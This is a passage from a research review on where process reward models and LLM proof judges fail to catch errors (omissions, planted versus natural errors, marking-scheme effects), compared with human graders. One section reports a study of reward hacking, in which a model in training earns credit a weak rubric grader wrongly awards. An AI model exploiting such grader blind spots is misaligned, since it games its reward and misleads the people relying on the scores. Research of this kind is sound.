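| Circularity | Assumes that the answer is 2, substitutes it, and declares it confirmed |
| Missing conditions | Divides both sides by x without considering x = 0 |
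| Misapplied theory | Uses the Pythagorean theorem on a triangle with no right angle |
| Contradiction between steps | Finds that n = 4 and later uses n = 5 |
| Subtly altered statement | Gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to n as n(n − 1)/2 |
| False statement | Counts 1 as a prime number |
| Confident falsehood | Says that 91 is obviously prime |

The ninth category consists of 165 correct solutions that reach the answer by a different route. It tests only for false alarms.

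### Missing conditions

The next table gives average PRMScores for 14 open PRMs and four proprietary critics (GPT-4o, o1-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models). It also gives the share of wrong steps caught, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B as the example PRM rather than an average, because the detailed results for two Skywork PRMs conflict with their main scores and would distort the average.

| Category | PRMScore, open PRMs | PRMScore, critics | Caught by Qwen PRM | Caught by critics |
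|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 50.5 | 64.6 | 5.4% | 50.2% |
| Circularity | 52.9 | 62.0 | 22.8% | 46.1% |
| Missing conditions | 54.4 | 61.6 | 24.1% | 35.4% |
| Misapplied theory | 56.3 | 70.4 | 58.7% | 80.7% |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 68.6 | 54.5% | 73.6% |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 65.6 | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| False statement | 61.5 | 72.4 | 50.6% | 62.5% |
| Confident falsehood | 64.2 | 70.7 | 64.1% | 63.5% |

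The low redundancy scores reveal little about how well PRMs judge reasoning, since redundant steps aren't wrong. PRM800K's neutral label often marks such steps, and developers who train on only two labels have usually counted neutral as correct, which trains the PRM to accept redundant steps. ReasonEval-7B, which judges redundancy separately from validity, has the best redundancy score of the open PRMs, at 61.0.

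Song and colleagues define circularity as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning loops back to an earlier step, but their example is closer to a fallacy. Given x² − x − 1 = 0, the task is to find x³ − 2x + 1. The altered solution assumes the value is 2, substitutes, and ends with the claim that simplifying confirms this. The answer is right, and writing out the algebra without the assumption would prove it, but a strict grader would still reject the argument as it stands.

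Among the other six categories, all four critics caught missing conditions least often, as did nine of the twelve PRMs whose detailed results are consistent. The other three PRMs are built on the Llemma model. The nine include PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, human labels and filtered automatic labels, so no single labelling method can explain the pattern. False alarms don't explain it either, because the critics' PRMScore, which takes them into account, is also lowest for missing conditions.

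Subtly altered statements are the next most often missed by the critics, which caught 62.5% of false statements but only 45.0% of those that GPT-4o had altered to look almost true. A confident tone didn't seem to make false statements harder for any verifier to catch. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B caught 33.5% of confident falsehoods and 16.2% of ordinary ones.

Some PRMs catch more errors late in a solution, so position may explain part of why PRMs score higher on some error types than on others. Apart from redundancy, they score lowest on circularity, missing conditions and misapplied theory, where the first error comes on average at steps 4.9, 6.2 and 6.8. They score highest on confident falsehoods, where the first error comes latest, at step 11.4 on average. Position can't explain the critics' results, because critics do about equally well throughout a solution. Critics also caught 80.7% of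 the wrong steps in misapplied theory, where errors begin almost as early as in missing conditions.

Some of the misses probably also occur because an omission has no obvious location, so a grader might notice it but flag a different step from the one GPT-4o marked. But the people who took the test scored 81.6 on missing conditions, close to their scores in other categories, so the labels can't be too unclear to use.

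The pattern extends beyond mathematics. Song and colleagues built a similar test with about 5,500 problems in biology, chemistry and physics. In all three subjects, missing conditions had the lowest average PRM score of these six categories, and subtly altered statements had the second lowest.

Two of the critics tested in PRMBench are reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, which allows a rough test of whether longer checking helps less with omissions than with other errors. Compared with GPT-4o, o1-mini scored higher on false statements, misapplied theory and confident falsehoods, but slightly lower on missing conditions and subtly altered statements. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 differed from the ordinary version in the same way. For example, it scored 71.0 rather than 66.0 on misapplied theory, but 60.3 rather than 61.8 on missing conditions. The differences are small,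 and o1-mini was tested on only 394 problems, or about 50 per category.

### Newer verifiers on the same categories

PRMBench's original results cover models from 2024 and early 2025. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) gives category scores for PRMs trained partly on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or ferrying cars. A formal language specifies when each action is allowed, so a program can score every possible action. An action that isn't allowed gets 0, one the solver will have to undo gets 0.5, and an optimal one gets 1. This produced about a million steps without labels from people or language models.

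The table shows PRMScores for two PRMs with and without the planning data. It also includes PathFinder-PRM, the verifier from Pala and colleagues that checks separately for math errors and consistency errors before it scores a step.

| Category | Trained on Math-Shepherd | With planning data | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | With planning data | PathFinder-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 46.7 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
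| Circularity | 50.2 | 55.7 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 65.8 |
| Missing conditions | 51.7 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Misapplied theory | 51.4 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 52.6 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| Subtly altered statement | 56.8 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 69.8 |
| False statement | 57.5 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Confident falsehood | 59.0 | 67.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 |

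The planning data raised every score but barely changed the order. It did not consistently help most with missing conditions, even though it teaches a PRM to reject actions whose preconditions are not met. Excluding redundancy and circularity, missing conditions gained the least of any category in the Math-Shepherd PRM (5.1 points) and the most in the Qwen PRM (2.6 points).

Pisano and Navigli also trained a PRM on planning data alone. It averaged only 18.4 on ProcessBench, yet it beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on missing conditions (59.2) and redundancy (59.1). The redundancy result makes sense because the planning scores penalize detours. These results support the view that the errors a verifier misses depend partly on its training data. However, this PRM also rejected more steps of every kind, and accepted only 81.4% of correct steps, compared with 95.4% for the Qwen PRM.

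PathFinder-PRM has a similar profile. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 69.5, against 67.0 for a version that Pala and colleagues trained without separating the two kinds of error. On PRMBench, separating them raised the score by 3.8 points for circularity and 1.4 for missing conditions, but lowered it by 1.3 for contradictions between steps, which are the clearest consistency errors. Learning to name a kind of error therefore does not always make the verifier better at detecting it. The paper does not report miss rates for the two kinds.

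### Omissions in Socratic-PRMBench

Li and colleagues sorted errors by what the faulty step was trying to do. Their six patterns are restating the problem, breaking it into parts, gathering relevant facts, deducing, checking earlier work, and combining results. The patterns cover 20 error types, spread across 2,995 solutions. GPT-4o again planted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded unconvincing ones. On a 10% sample, Gemini's decisions matched those of human volunteers 93.3% of the time.

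Scores varied widely between patterns. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged about 79 on errors in combining results but only 57 on errors in breaking a problem into parts. The averages for o3-mini were 81 and 65.

Four of the six patterns have separate error types for missing and redundant material, so the benchmark can be used to test whether omissions are especially hard to detect. The table gives the average published PRMScore for each of three groups: the four redundancy types, the four omission types, and the three types in which a deduction reaches a wrong conclusion.

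| Grader | Redundant material | Missing material | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 59.5 | 61.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.0 | 66.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 76.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 62.9 | 72.9 | 76.8 |
| o3-mini | 64.4 | 73.6 | 81.9 |

The last three graders are reasoning models. All of them beat GPT-4o by about 10 points or more on wrong conclusions, but none beat it by more than a point on missing material. Within deduction alone, o3-mini scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o on wrong conclusions and 0.7 points higher on missing premises. This difference is larger and clearer than the one in PRMBench, and it suggests that the recent gains in verification have come mostly from checking what is written.

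How hard an omission is to catch depends on the kind of step. When a step combined earlier results, all eleven graders did worse if it left out a needed result than if it contradicted one or drew an unsound conclusion. But when a step broke the problem into parts, nine of the eleven did better with a missing part than with an unsound one. A missing part may be easier to notice because the problem itself shows what the parts should cover. To catch a missing result, the grader has to remember the earlier results and notice that the step didn't use one of them.

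Li and colleagues emphasize that redundancy was harder to detect than other errors in three of the patterns. Deduction is an exception, since the Qwen PRM scored higher on redundant premises (72.4) than on missing ones (66.6).

### Wrong credit from a weak and a strong grader

Both benchmarks use steps from solutions to problems with definite answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that check answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. The grader decides which criteria each answer meets, and the model in training earns reward for those criteria.

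Researchers trained the same small Qwen model with two graders, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies rechecked the criteria that the grader had newly credited. A credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it. Under the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects.

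The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to describe why each of the 53,447 wrong credits had happened, and grouped the descriptions.

| Reason for the wrong credit | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer met only part of a requirement | 36.0% |
| The grader treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% |
| The answer covered the right topic or a related idea, but not the required claim | 29.4% |

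In most of the first-row cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Incomplete lists made up only about 3% of the total. The second row includes answers that made the main claim but left out the required reason or qualification.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these failures reflect basic limits of grading against criteria, not the weaknesses of a particular model. If so, a better grader would make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

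At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. In the criteria analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. When a grader wrongly credits such a criterion, the answer lacks the required content, so nearly all wrong credits will look like omissions. Both graders also worked from the same criteria, which would tend to make their mistakes similar. The study reports what share of the mistakes involved partly met requirements, but not how many such requirements there were to catch, so it doesn't show that they are a blind spot. The reference judgments also come from language models, which may overlook some omissions.

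### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error can differ from one that a model makes while trying to solve a problem, and an example from Song and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The problem is to find the product of four terms of the form 1 + cos θ. The solution correctly reduces this product to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o's planted error begins in the next step, which introduces the formula for the sum of two sines, although the solution needs a product. After working through the formula, the solution includes a remark that it doesn't help, then gives the correct answer of 1/8 without deriving it.

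PRMBench labels all eight of these steps as wrong, but four are true: a statement of the formula, two applications of it, and a remark that it doesn't help. The first false calculation is in the fifth of the eight steps, which replaces 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8), about 1.31, with √2, about 1.41.

ReasonEval-7B rejected that step, the one that repeated its result, and the one that gave the answer without support. It accepted the other five, so PRMBench counts five misses, although four of those steps contain nothing false. Math-Shepherd's verifier also accepted the false calculation, which is a real miss. The solution ends with a statement that "the mistake" did not change the result, which a model would be unlikely to write about an error it had not detected.

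One example can't show how often such labels occur, but the scores also suggest that planted errors are unrepresentative. In results listed by Pisano and Navigli, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the first error in 68.0% of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench's MATH set, where the errors are natural. On PRMBench, whose problems come from the same source, it rejected the first wrong step only 37.8% of the time, even though an earlier false alarm doesn't count against it there. Excluding redundancy and circularity, the rate ranged from 17.7% for missing conditions to 70.4% for confident falsehoods. PRMBench's miss rates are therefore not a reliable guide to the rates in ordinary use. The ranking of categories is more trustworthy, but natural omissions may also be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

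There is some evidence about natural errors, though nobody has sorted enough of them by type to compare miss rates. Pisano and Navigli read 100 cases from several benchmarks and found that PRMs trained with planning data were better at catching mistakes in how a solution set up the problem. One solution to a counting problem allowed only arrangements that kept three groups of objects together, leaving out valid arrangements that mixed them. A PRM trained without planning data kept giving fairly high scores after this mistake. The arithmetic after such a mistake can be correct, which may be why a PRM trained mostly on ordinary deductions misses the mistake.

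*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from problems with pictures, in which a PRM rewards a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that isn't in the picture. The paper's remedy extracts facts from the image separately. When the solution's visual claims don't match those facts, it gives less weight to the scores of steps that depend on the image. This raised one large Qwen model's F1, averaged over correct and wrong steps, from 58.5 to 65.5, but raised GPT-4o-mini's by less than a point.

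### Miscounts, wrong periods and lost terms

None of these tests isolates the errors that OpenAI's 2023 verifier accepted. In PRMBench, the solution that gave a period of 12 instead of 10 could count as a false statement or as a contradiction between steps. The lost x terms in the dog-walking problem would count as a false statement, as would a wrong definition. A verifier could miss most miscounts and still score well in either category. Song and colleagues cite an earlier classification of mathematical errors, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), but note that it was not designed for PRMs and lacks detailed labels for individual steps.

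A better test would use pairs of errors that differ in kind but are otherwise alike. For example, a solution that counts the whole numbers from 8 to 20 inclusive could contain either a miscount, 20 − 8 = 12, or an arithmetic slip, 20 − 8 + 1 = 14. Both errors put a wrong number in the same place. If verifiers accept the miscount much more often than the slip across hundreds of such pairs, they are particularly weak at catching miscounts. Similar pairs could compare a wrong period with a miscopied number, or a missing case with a case that contains a false calculation.

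The test would also need natural errors of each type, so experts would have to find and sort errors in solutions from several models. If the planted and natural errors gave the same ranking, researchers could rely on planted errors, which are much easier to produce. For omissions, the scoring should count a rejection as correct at any step between the gap and the first conclusion that depends on it, so that graders don't lose credit over where they locate the omission.

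To compare cautious and lenient verifiers fairly, researchers should set each one's cutoff so that it rejects the same share of correct steps, say 5%. With 400 errors of each type, a measured miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect most of the differences between categories in PRMBench.

Testing the same model with different labels, and then with different amounts of checking, would help show whether a particular weakness comes from the labels or from too little checking.

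## Where language model judges and expert graders disagree on full proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so an LLM judge has to find any gaps and decide how serious they are. A judge that overlooks a fatal error will give nearly the same grade as one that notices it but takes off only one mark. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare judges with expert graders on whole proofs, and some quote enough of the judges' comments to distinguish these two failures.

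### University-level proofs

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs from 0 to 1, giving 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a sound proof with a lapse in exposition. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs, using rubrics the experts had revised.

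A score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. The two approximate figures follow from the others in the same row.

| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed (misses) | Sound proofs failed (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

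DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancel out. Out of every 100 proofs, it passes about 13 that the experts failed and fails about 8 that they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro has a higher pass rate but disagrees with the experts on fewer proofs, about 18 in 100.

In some of these misses, the judge detects the error but underrates it. Many proofs scored 0.75 because they were well built but had a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing uniform convergence (a sequence of functions approaches its limit at one rate everywhere) with pointwise convergence (the rate can differ from point to point). A judge that detects this confusion but classifies it as an exposition flaw gives 0.9, which counts as a miss.

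The graders' comments suggest that experts penalized flawed proofs more heavily than the judges did. Experts took off marks for broken logical dependencies, missing assumptions and false premises, while the judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. In one algorithms problem, a model assumed the graph was finite to make its induction work, although the problem didn't say so. In a graph theory problem, another model assumed the correspondence it needed to prove and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. Experts often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof assumed finiteness or used an advanced theorem to skip the main derivation.

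The judges' scores exceeded the experts' by the most in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite objects. On average, Llama 4 Maverick scored these proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. Both also tended to favor proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were below 0.2, so formatting can explain only a small part of the excess.

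### Noticing an error without penalizing it

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones but gave the incomplete ones too many marks. The model graded 90 of its own solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and solutions by twelve models to problems from the 2025 IMO and its American counterpart, the USAMO. The second set originally had 385 solutions, but the researchers dropped most of those that human graders had given a 0.

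Gemini was instructed to find every error before grading each proof out of 7. Given only the problem and the proof, it almost never gave a grade below 3. Its grade was within one point of the human grade for 32% of the contest solutions, whereas giving every solution the most common grade would have achieved 56%. Mahdavi and colleagues' explanation is that confirming a complete proof is easier than judging how much progress an incomplete one makes, especially when the judge couldn't finish the argument itself.

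In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) quote LLM judges' responses that identify an error but still give a high grade. They inserted errors by hand into correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, producing 48 proofs that two experts graded out of 7. One proof, about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle, links people to single cupcakes when it should link them to segments of the circle. It then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in one group with a different partner in another. The experts gave the proof 0 because everything depends on the wrong set-up. Gemini 3 Pro deducted marks for the set-up but gave full marks to the two later parts that rely on it. Its grades averaged 5.25 over 16 attempts.

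Gemini 3 Pro gave another proof a 7 on all 16 attempts, while the experts gave it a 5. In at least one attempt, the model identified an off-by-one error in an index in the induction but treated it as a typo. On a stricter reading, the error means the induction hypothesis doesn't apply to the expression it is supposed to simplify.

Telling Gemini to check more carefully would not have fixed either grade, since it had already found the errors. Taking the majority grade from 16 attempts was no more accurate overall than using a single attempt. All 16 attempts gave the same grade on 38 of the proofs.

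Ospanov and colleagues did better by having the model write the best possible case for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how well each case held up. This cut Gemini's average over-grading from 1.38 points to 0.34. Some of the improvement comes from breaking ties in favour of the lower grade, which makes the method stricter. That rule alone produced the correct grade of 5 for the proof with the wrong index. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, the method overcorrected, moving grades from nearly two points too high to about one point too low.

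How much to penalize a nearly complete proof is partly a matter of judgment. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory, and both human experts and an LLM judge graded the proofs. The judge and the experts disagreed systematically, particularly on proofs that were wordy or almost complete. Pairs of human graders had agreement scores between 0.48 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so some of the judge's disagreements with an expert may be no worse than those between two experts.

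### How reference solutions and marking schemes help

A judge can do better if it has a correct solution to compare with the proof, or a marking scheme that lists the points for each part. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They collected 435 proofs written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, which experts used as a guide when grading the proofs out of 7. Two experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

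The table shows each judge's average distance from the expert grade. The figure in brackets is the average difference, which is positive if the judge was too generous.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
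| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Every judge graded too generously when given neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution, and the marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution. Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids. Taking the median of the five grades lowered the average error to 0.93.

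The extra material helped o3 find errors. With all of it, o3 found that an inequality in one proof of a Putnam problem (from a North American undergraduate competition) fails for some values, and gave the proof 1 point. Without it, o3 called the same proof essentially correct and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs whose grades differed most with and without the extra material, all by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental error. These cases compare o3 with itself rather than with an expert, but they show how easily good presentation can mislead a judge that has nothing to compare the proof with. On problems o3 could not solve, it gave an average of 1.4 points more without the extra material than with it.

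Some of the marking scheme's benefit, however, came from telling the judge how the experts had divided up the marks. With the reference solution alone, o3's average error was 1.33. Adding the scheme the experts had used lowered it to 0.96. Adding a newly written scheme instead lowered it only to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme, which is less than half the improvement. The experts could also consult an AI-written assessment while grading, which may have brought their grades closer to the judges'.

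RefGrader avoids the problem of a shared scheme. In its full version, Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the reference solution closest to the proof, writes its own marking scheme from it, and then grades the proof. With one way of writing the scheme, this cut the average error from 2.32 to 1.26 on the contest solutions and from 1.76 to 1.20 on the shortlist problems. Showing Gemini a reference solution without a scheme reduced the errors only to 2.27 and 1.58. A marking scheme can therefore help even if the human graders never used it.

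### How a marking scheme can turn checking into matching

Ospanov and colleagues got results less favorable to marking schemes. They tested 20 models on the 48 proofs with inserted errors, and most of the models graded the proofs twice. They first saw only the problem and the proof (the "blind" version). In the "full" version, they also received a reference solution and a marking scheme, and were asked for a mark on each item in the scheme.

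They measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − (sum of squared grade differences) / (sum expected by chance)

The measure squares the differences between scores, so a seven-point difference counts 49 times as much as a one-point difference. As with the GTBench scores, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the full version or exceeded 0.53 with the blind version.

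Adding the scheme and reference solution improved agreement on average but made it worse for several models. The table gives averages over single attempts.

| Judge | QWK, blind | QWK, full | Average over-grading, blind | Average over-grading, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.40 | 0.63 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
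| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 | −0.15 | +1.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.91 |

In one extreme case, experts gave a geometry proof 2 out of 7. Kimi-K2.5's blind grades averaged 1.94, and its comments pointed out that the proof treats two parallel lines as perpendicular and relies on a shape being a rectangle when it isn't. With the full version, Kimi gave the same proof 7 on all 16 attempts. It awarded the marks for showing that a certain point is the center of a circle, although its blind comments had rejected the steps leading to that claim. Ospanov and colleagues chose this proof because the gap was so large. Over all 48 proofs, Kimi's average error rose much less, from 1.88 points to 2.23.

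With a marking scheme, a weaker judge may look for text that matches each item instead of checking the proof. Each item describes part of a correct proof, such as applying Hall's theorem, so a wrong proof that follows the right outline contains matching text for almost every item. Marking item by item also hides dependencies between steps. Suppose a scheme gives 1 point for defining a graph, 3 for applying a theorem to it and 3 for finishing the argument. A proof that defines the wrong graph but does everything else correctly for it gets 6 out of 7 if the judge marks each item separately. A grader who reads the proof as a single argument might give it 0.

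Matching can stop a judge from detecting an error at all. In one blind comment, GPT-5 Mini flagged a chain of inequalities in a proof as lacking a clear derivation. With the marking scheme, it labeled the same chain clear and valid and gave the proof full marks on every attempt, whereas the experts gave it 1.

The experiment can't show that the marking scheme itself is responsible, because the full version also added a reference solution and asked for a list of marks instead of one grade. Having the judge read the scheme and then give a single grade would separate these effects. There is some reason to suspect the reference solution too. In Ma and colleagues' table, adding one to a marking scheme made all six judges more generous and five of them less accurate, as one would expect if judges give credit to proofs for resembling a correct one.

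A marking scheme and a reference solution made judges stricter in one study and more generous in the other. With this help, GPT-5, which was tested in both, graded Ma and colleagues' proofs about 0.7 points lower and Ospanov and colleagues' about 1.6 points higher. The results probably differ because the proofs were produced differently. Ospanov and colleagues damaged correct solutions, which left most of the steps in the marking scheme intact. Ma and colleagues' proofs came from models trying to solve the problems, and failed attempts often never reach those steps. If this is right, marking schemes are most likely to inflate grades for flawed proofs that closely imitate a correct one. Rewarding a model for satisfying such a judge would then encourage proofs of that kind.

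*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes another grader that uses reference solutions and marking guidelines, built for the olympiad-style proof problems in IMO-ProofBench. It missed some high-level logical errors but also raised points that human graders may overlook. Ospanov and colleagues tried its instructions with four models on their 48 proofs. With majority voting, QWK ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, and for every model it was slightly lower than with ProofGrader's instructions.

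Adding rules to a rubric may have little effect on how a language model grades. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The experts had not graded by this rule, so enforcing it should have lowered the model's agreement with them, but the correlation barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that the model's existing standard of correctness affects its grading more than such instructions do.

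### Judges that are too harsh

ProofGrader was too harsh slightly more often than it was too generous, grading 12.2% of proofs more than one point too low and 10.8% more than one point too high. Models sometimes abandon one approach and then write a correct proof. People grade the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalized the abandoned attempt, sometimes giving a correct proof almost no marks. In other cases it took marks off twice for the same flaw, or rejected all the geometry that followed a mislabelled point.

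In QEDBench, judges often gave complex analysis proofs lower scores than experts did. DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think the judges penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that specialists leave out. They also suspect that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 marked down correct algorithms that departed from a familiar template, but those scores differed from the experts' by only 0.05 and 0.07.

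Marking schemes could make judges harsher towards unusual proofs, because a scheme usually follows the official solution. Ma and colleagues' experts complained that the automatically written schemes gave partial credit for steps along the official route but left out weaker, meaningful results reached another way. When the researchers told o3 to follow the scheme strictly and penalize any departure, its grades fell to an average of 0.30 points below the experts' and its error rose from 0.96 to 1.10. Its grades were almost unbiased when the instructions allowed equivalent alternatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the strict instructions, probably because they had been too generous.

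There is little direct evidence on whether language model judges grade unusual but valid proofs too harshly. Ospanov and colleagues' set can't be used to test this, since all of its proofs started from a reference solution. A proper test would need correct proofs of the same problem by common and uncommon methods, with experts confirming that each one deserves full marks.

### Which errors recur

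The three studies that describe the judges' mistakes in most detail, by Ospanov and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Gonzalez and colleagues, all found that judges gave too much credit to well-organized proofs whose central argument fails. Judges in these studies also treated fatal errors as minor. Ospanov and colleagues' judge excused a wrong index as a typo, and ProofGrader treated a false claim that a function is never negative as a missing justification. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that judges graded incomplete proofs too generously, though they inferred this mainly from the pattern of grades.

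Unchecked conditions appear in two of the studies. QEDBench reports missing assumptions, and ProofGrader gave too much credit to an elaborate argument that never verified that its paths don't cross. This is consistent with step-by-step tests, where verifiers also have trouble with omissions. Two studies also found that judges demanded routine details that experts did not require.

Only Ma and colleagues describe judges penalizing abandoned attempts. Only QEDBench reports the leniency in combinatorics, whereas ProofGrader erred most often in algebra and geometry. The studies conflict on whether judges favor proofs from their own model family. In Ma and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many and o3's proofs 0.09 too few, but Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no such effect after controlling for proof quality.

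An error that recurs across studies is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge or one set of problems, but its recurrence doesn't show how common it is. Most descriptions of these errors come from cases researchers picked because the grades were far apart. An error that changes a grade by one or two points would rarely appear among them, even if judges made it on half the proofs.

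## What human graders miss, and how far verifiers miss the same

People who check calculations usually miss a large share of the errors. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total looked for errors in spreadsheets, and found an average detection rate of 60%. Experience may not help much. In a 1993 experiment that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

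Spreadsheets are reasonably comparable to step-by-step solutions because each formula is a small step that later formulas depend on. Researchers have also sorted spreadsheet errors by type, which is rare in studies of people grading mathematics.

### What people miss in calculations

People find an error less often when the result looks normal. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, reports that proofreaders find close to 90% of misspellings that don't form a word, but only about 70% of those that form another word.

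In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people with an average of nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 errors planted in a spreadsheet. Anderson also ran 11 automatic checking tools on it. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) lists the results, and the table gives seven of them.

| Planted error | Found by people | Average score of the tools |
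|---|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| A formula does its operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| A formula uses the number 25 instead of cell C25 | 55% | 36% |
| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| The data contain a typing error | 32% | 0% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A date will fail after 1999 (the Y2K problem) | 2% | 36% |

Over all 15 errors, people averaged 37% and the tools 27%. The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated from the full list, is −0.03, so how hard people found an error doesn't help predict whether the tools missed it. The tools apply fixed rules and have little in common with a learned verifier, but the results show that people and software can miss quite different errors.

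Anderson chose which errors to plant, and he may have chosen ones that suit such tools. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 mistakes of their own while projecting a company's income. Other students found 56% of these, in line with earlier results for planted errors. Five students also looked up every error with two checking tools, and only 5 of the 970 look-ups turned up a useful warning. In one earlier study with planted errors, four tools had scored between 27% and 84%. Part of the difference may be because Aurigemma and Panko tested only the automatic warnings and not the tools' maps of a spreadsheet's structure. Still, results on planted errors had predicted people's performance fairly well but the software's very poorly. A comparison of people and verifiers that relies on planted errors could be wrong in the same way.

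Aurigemma and Panko also separated planning errors, where the student had the wrong idea, from execution errors, where the student had the right idea but entered it wrongly. The inspectors found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors. That difference could be chance, since there were only 16 execution errors. The published counts for the two kinds also don't quite add up.

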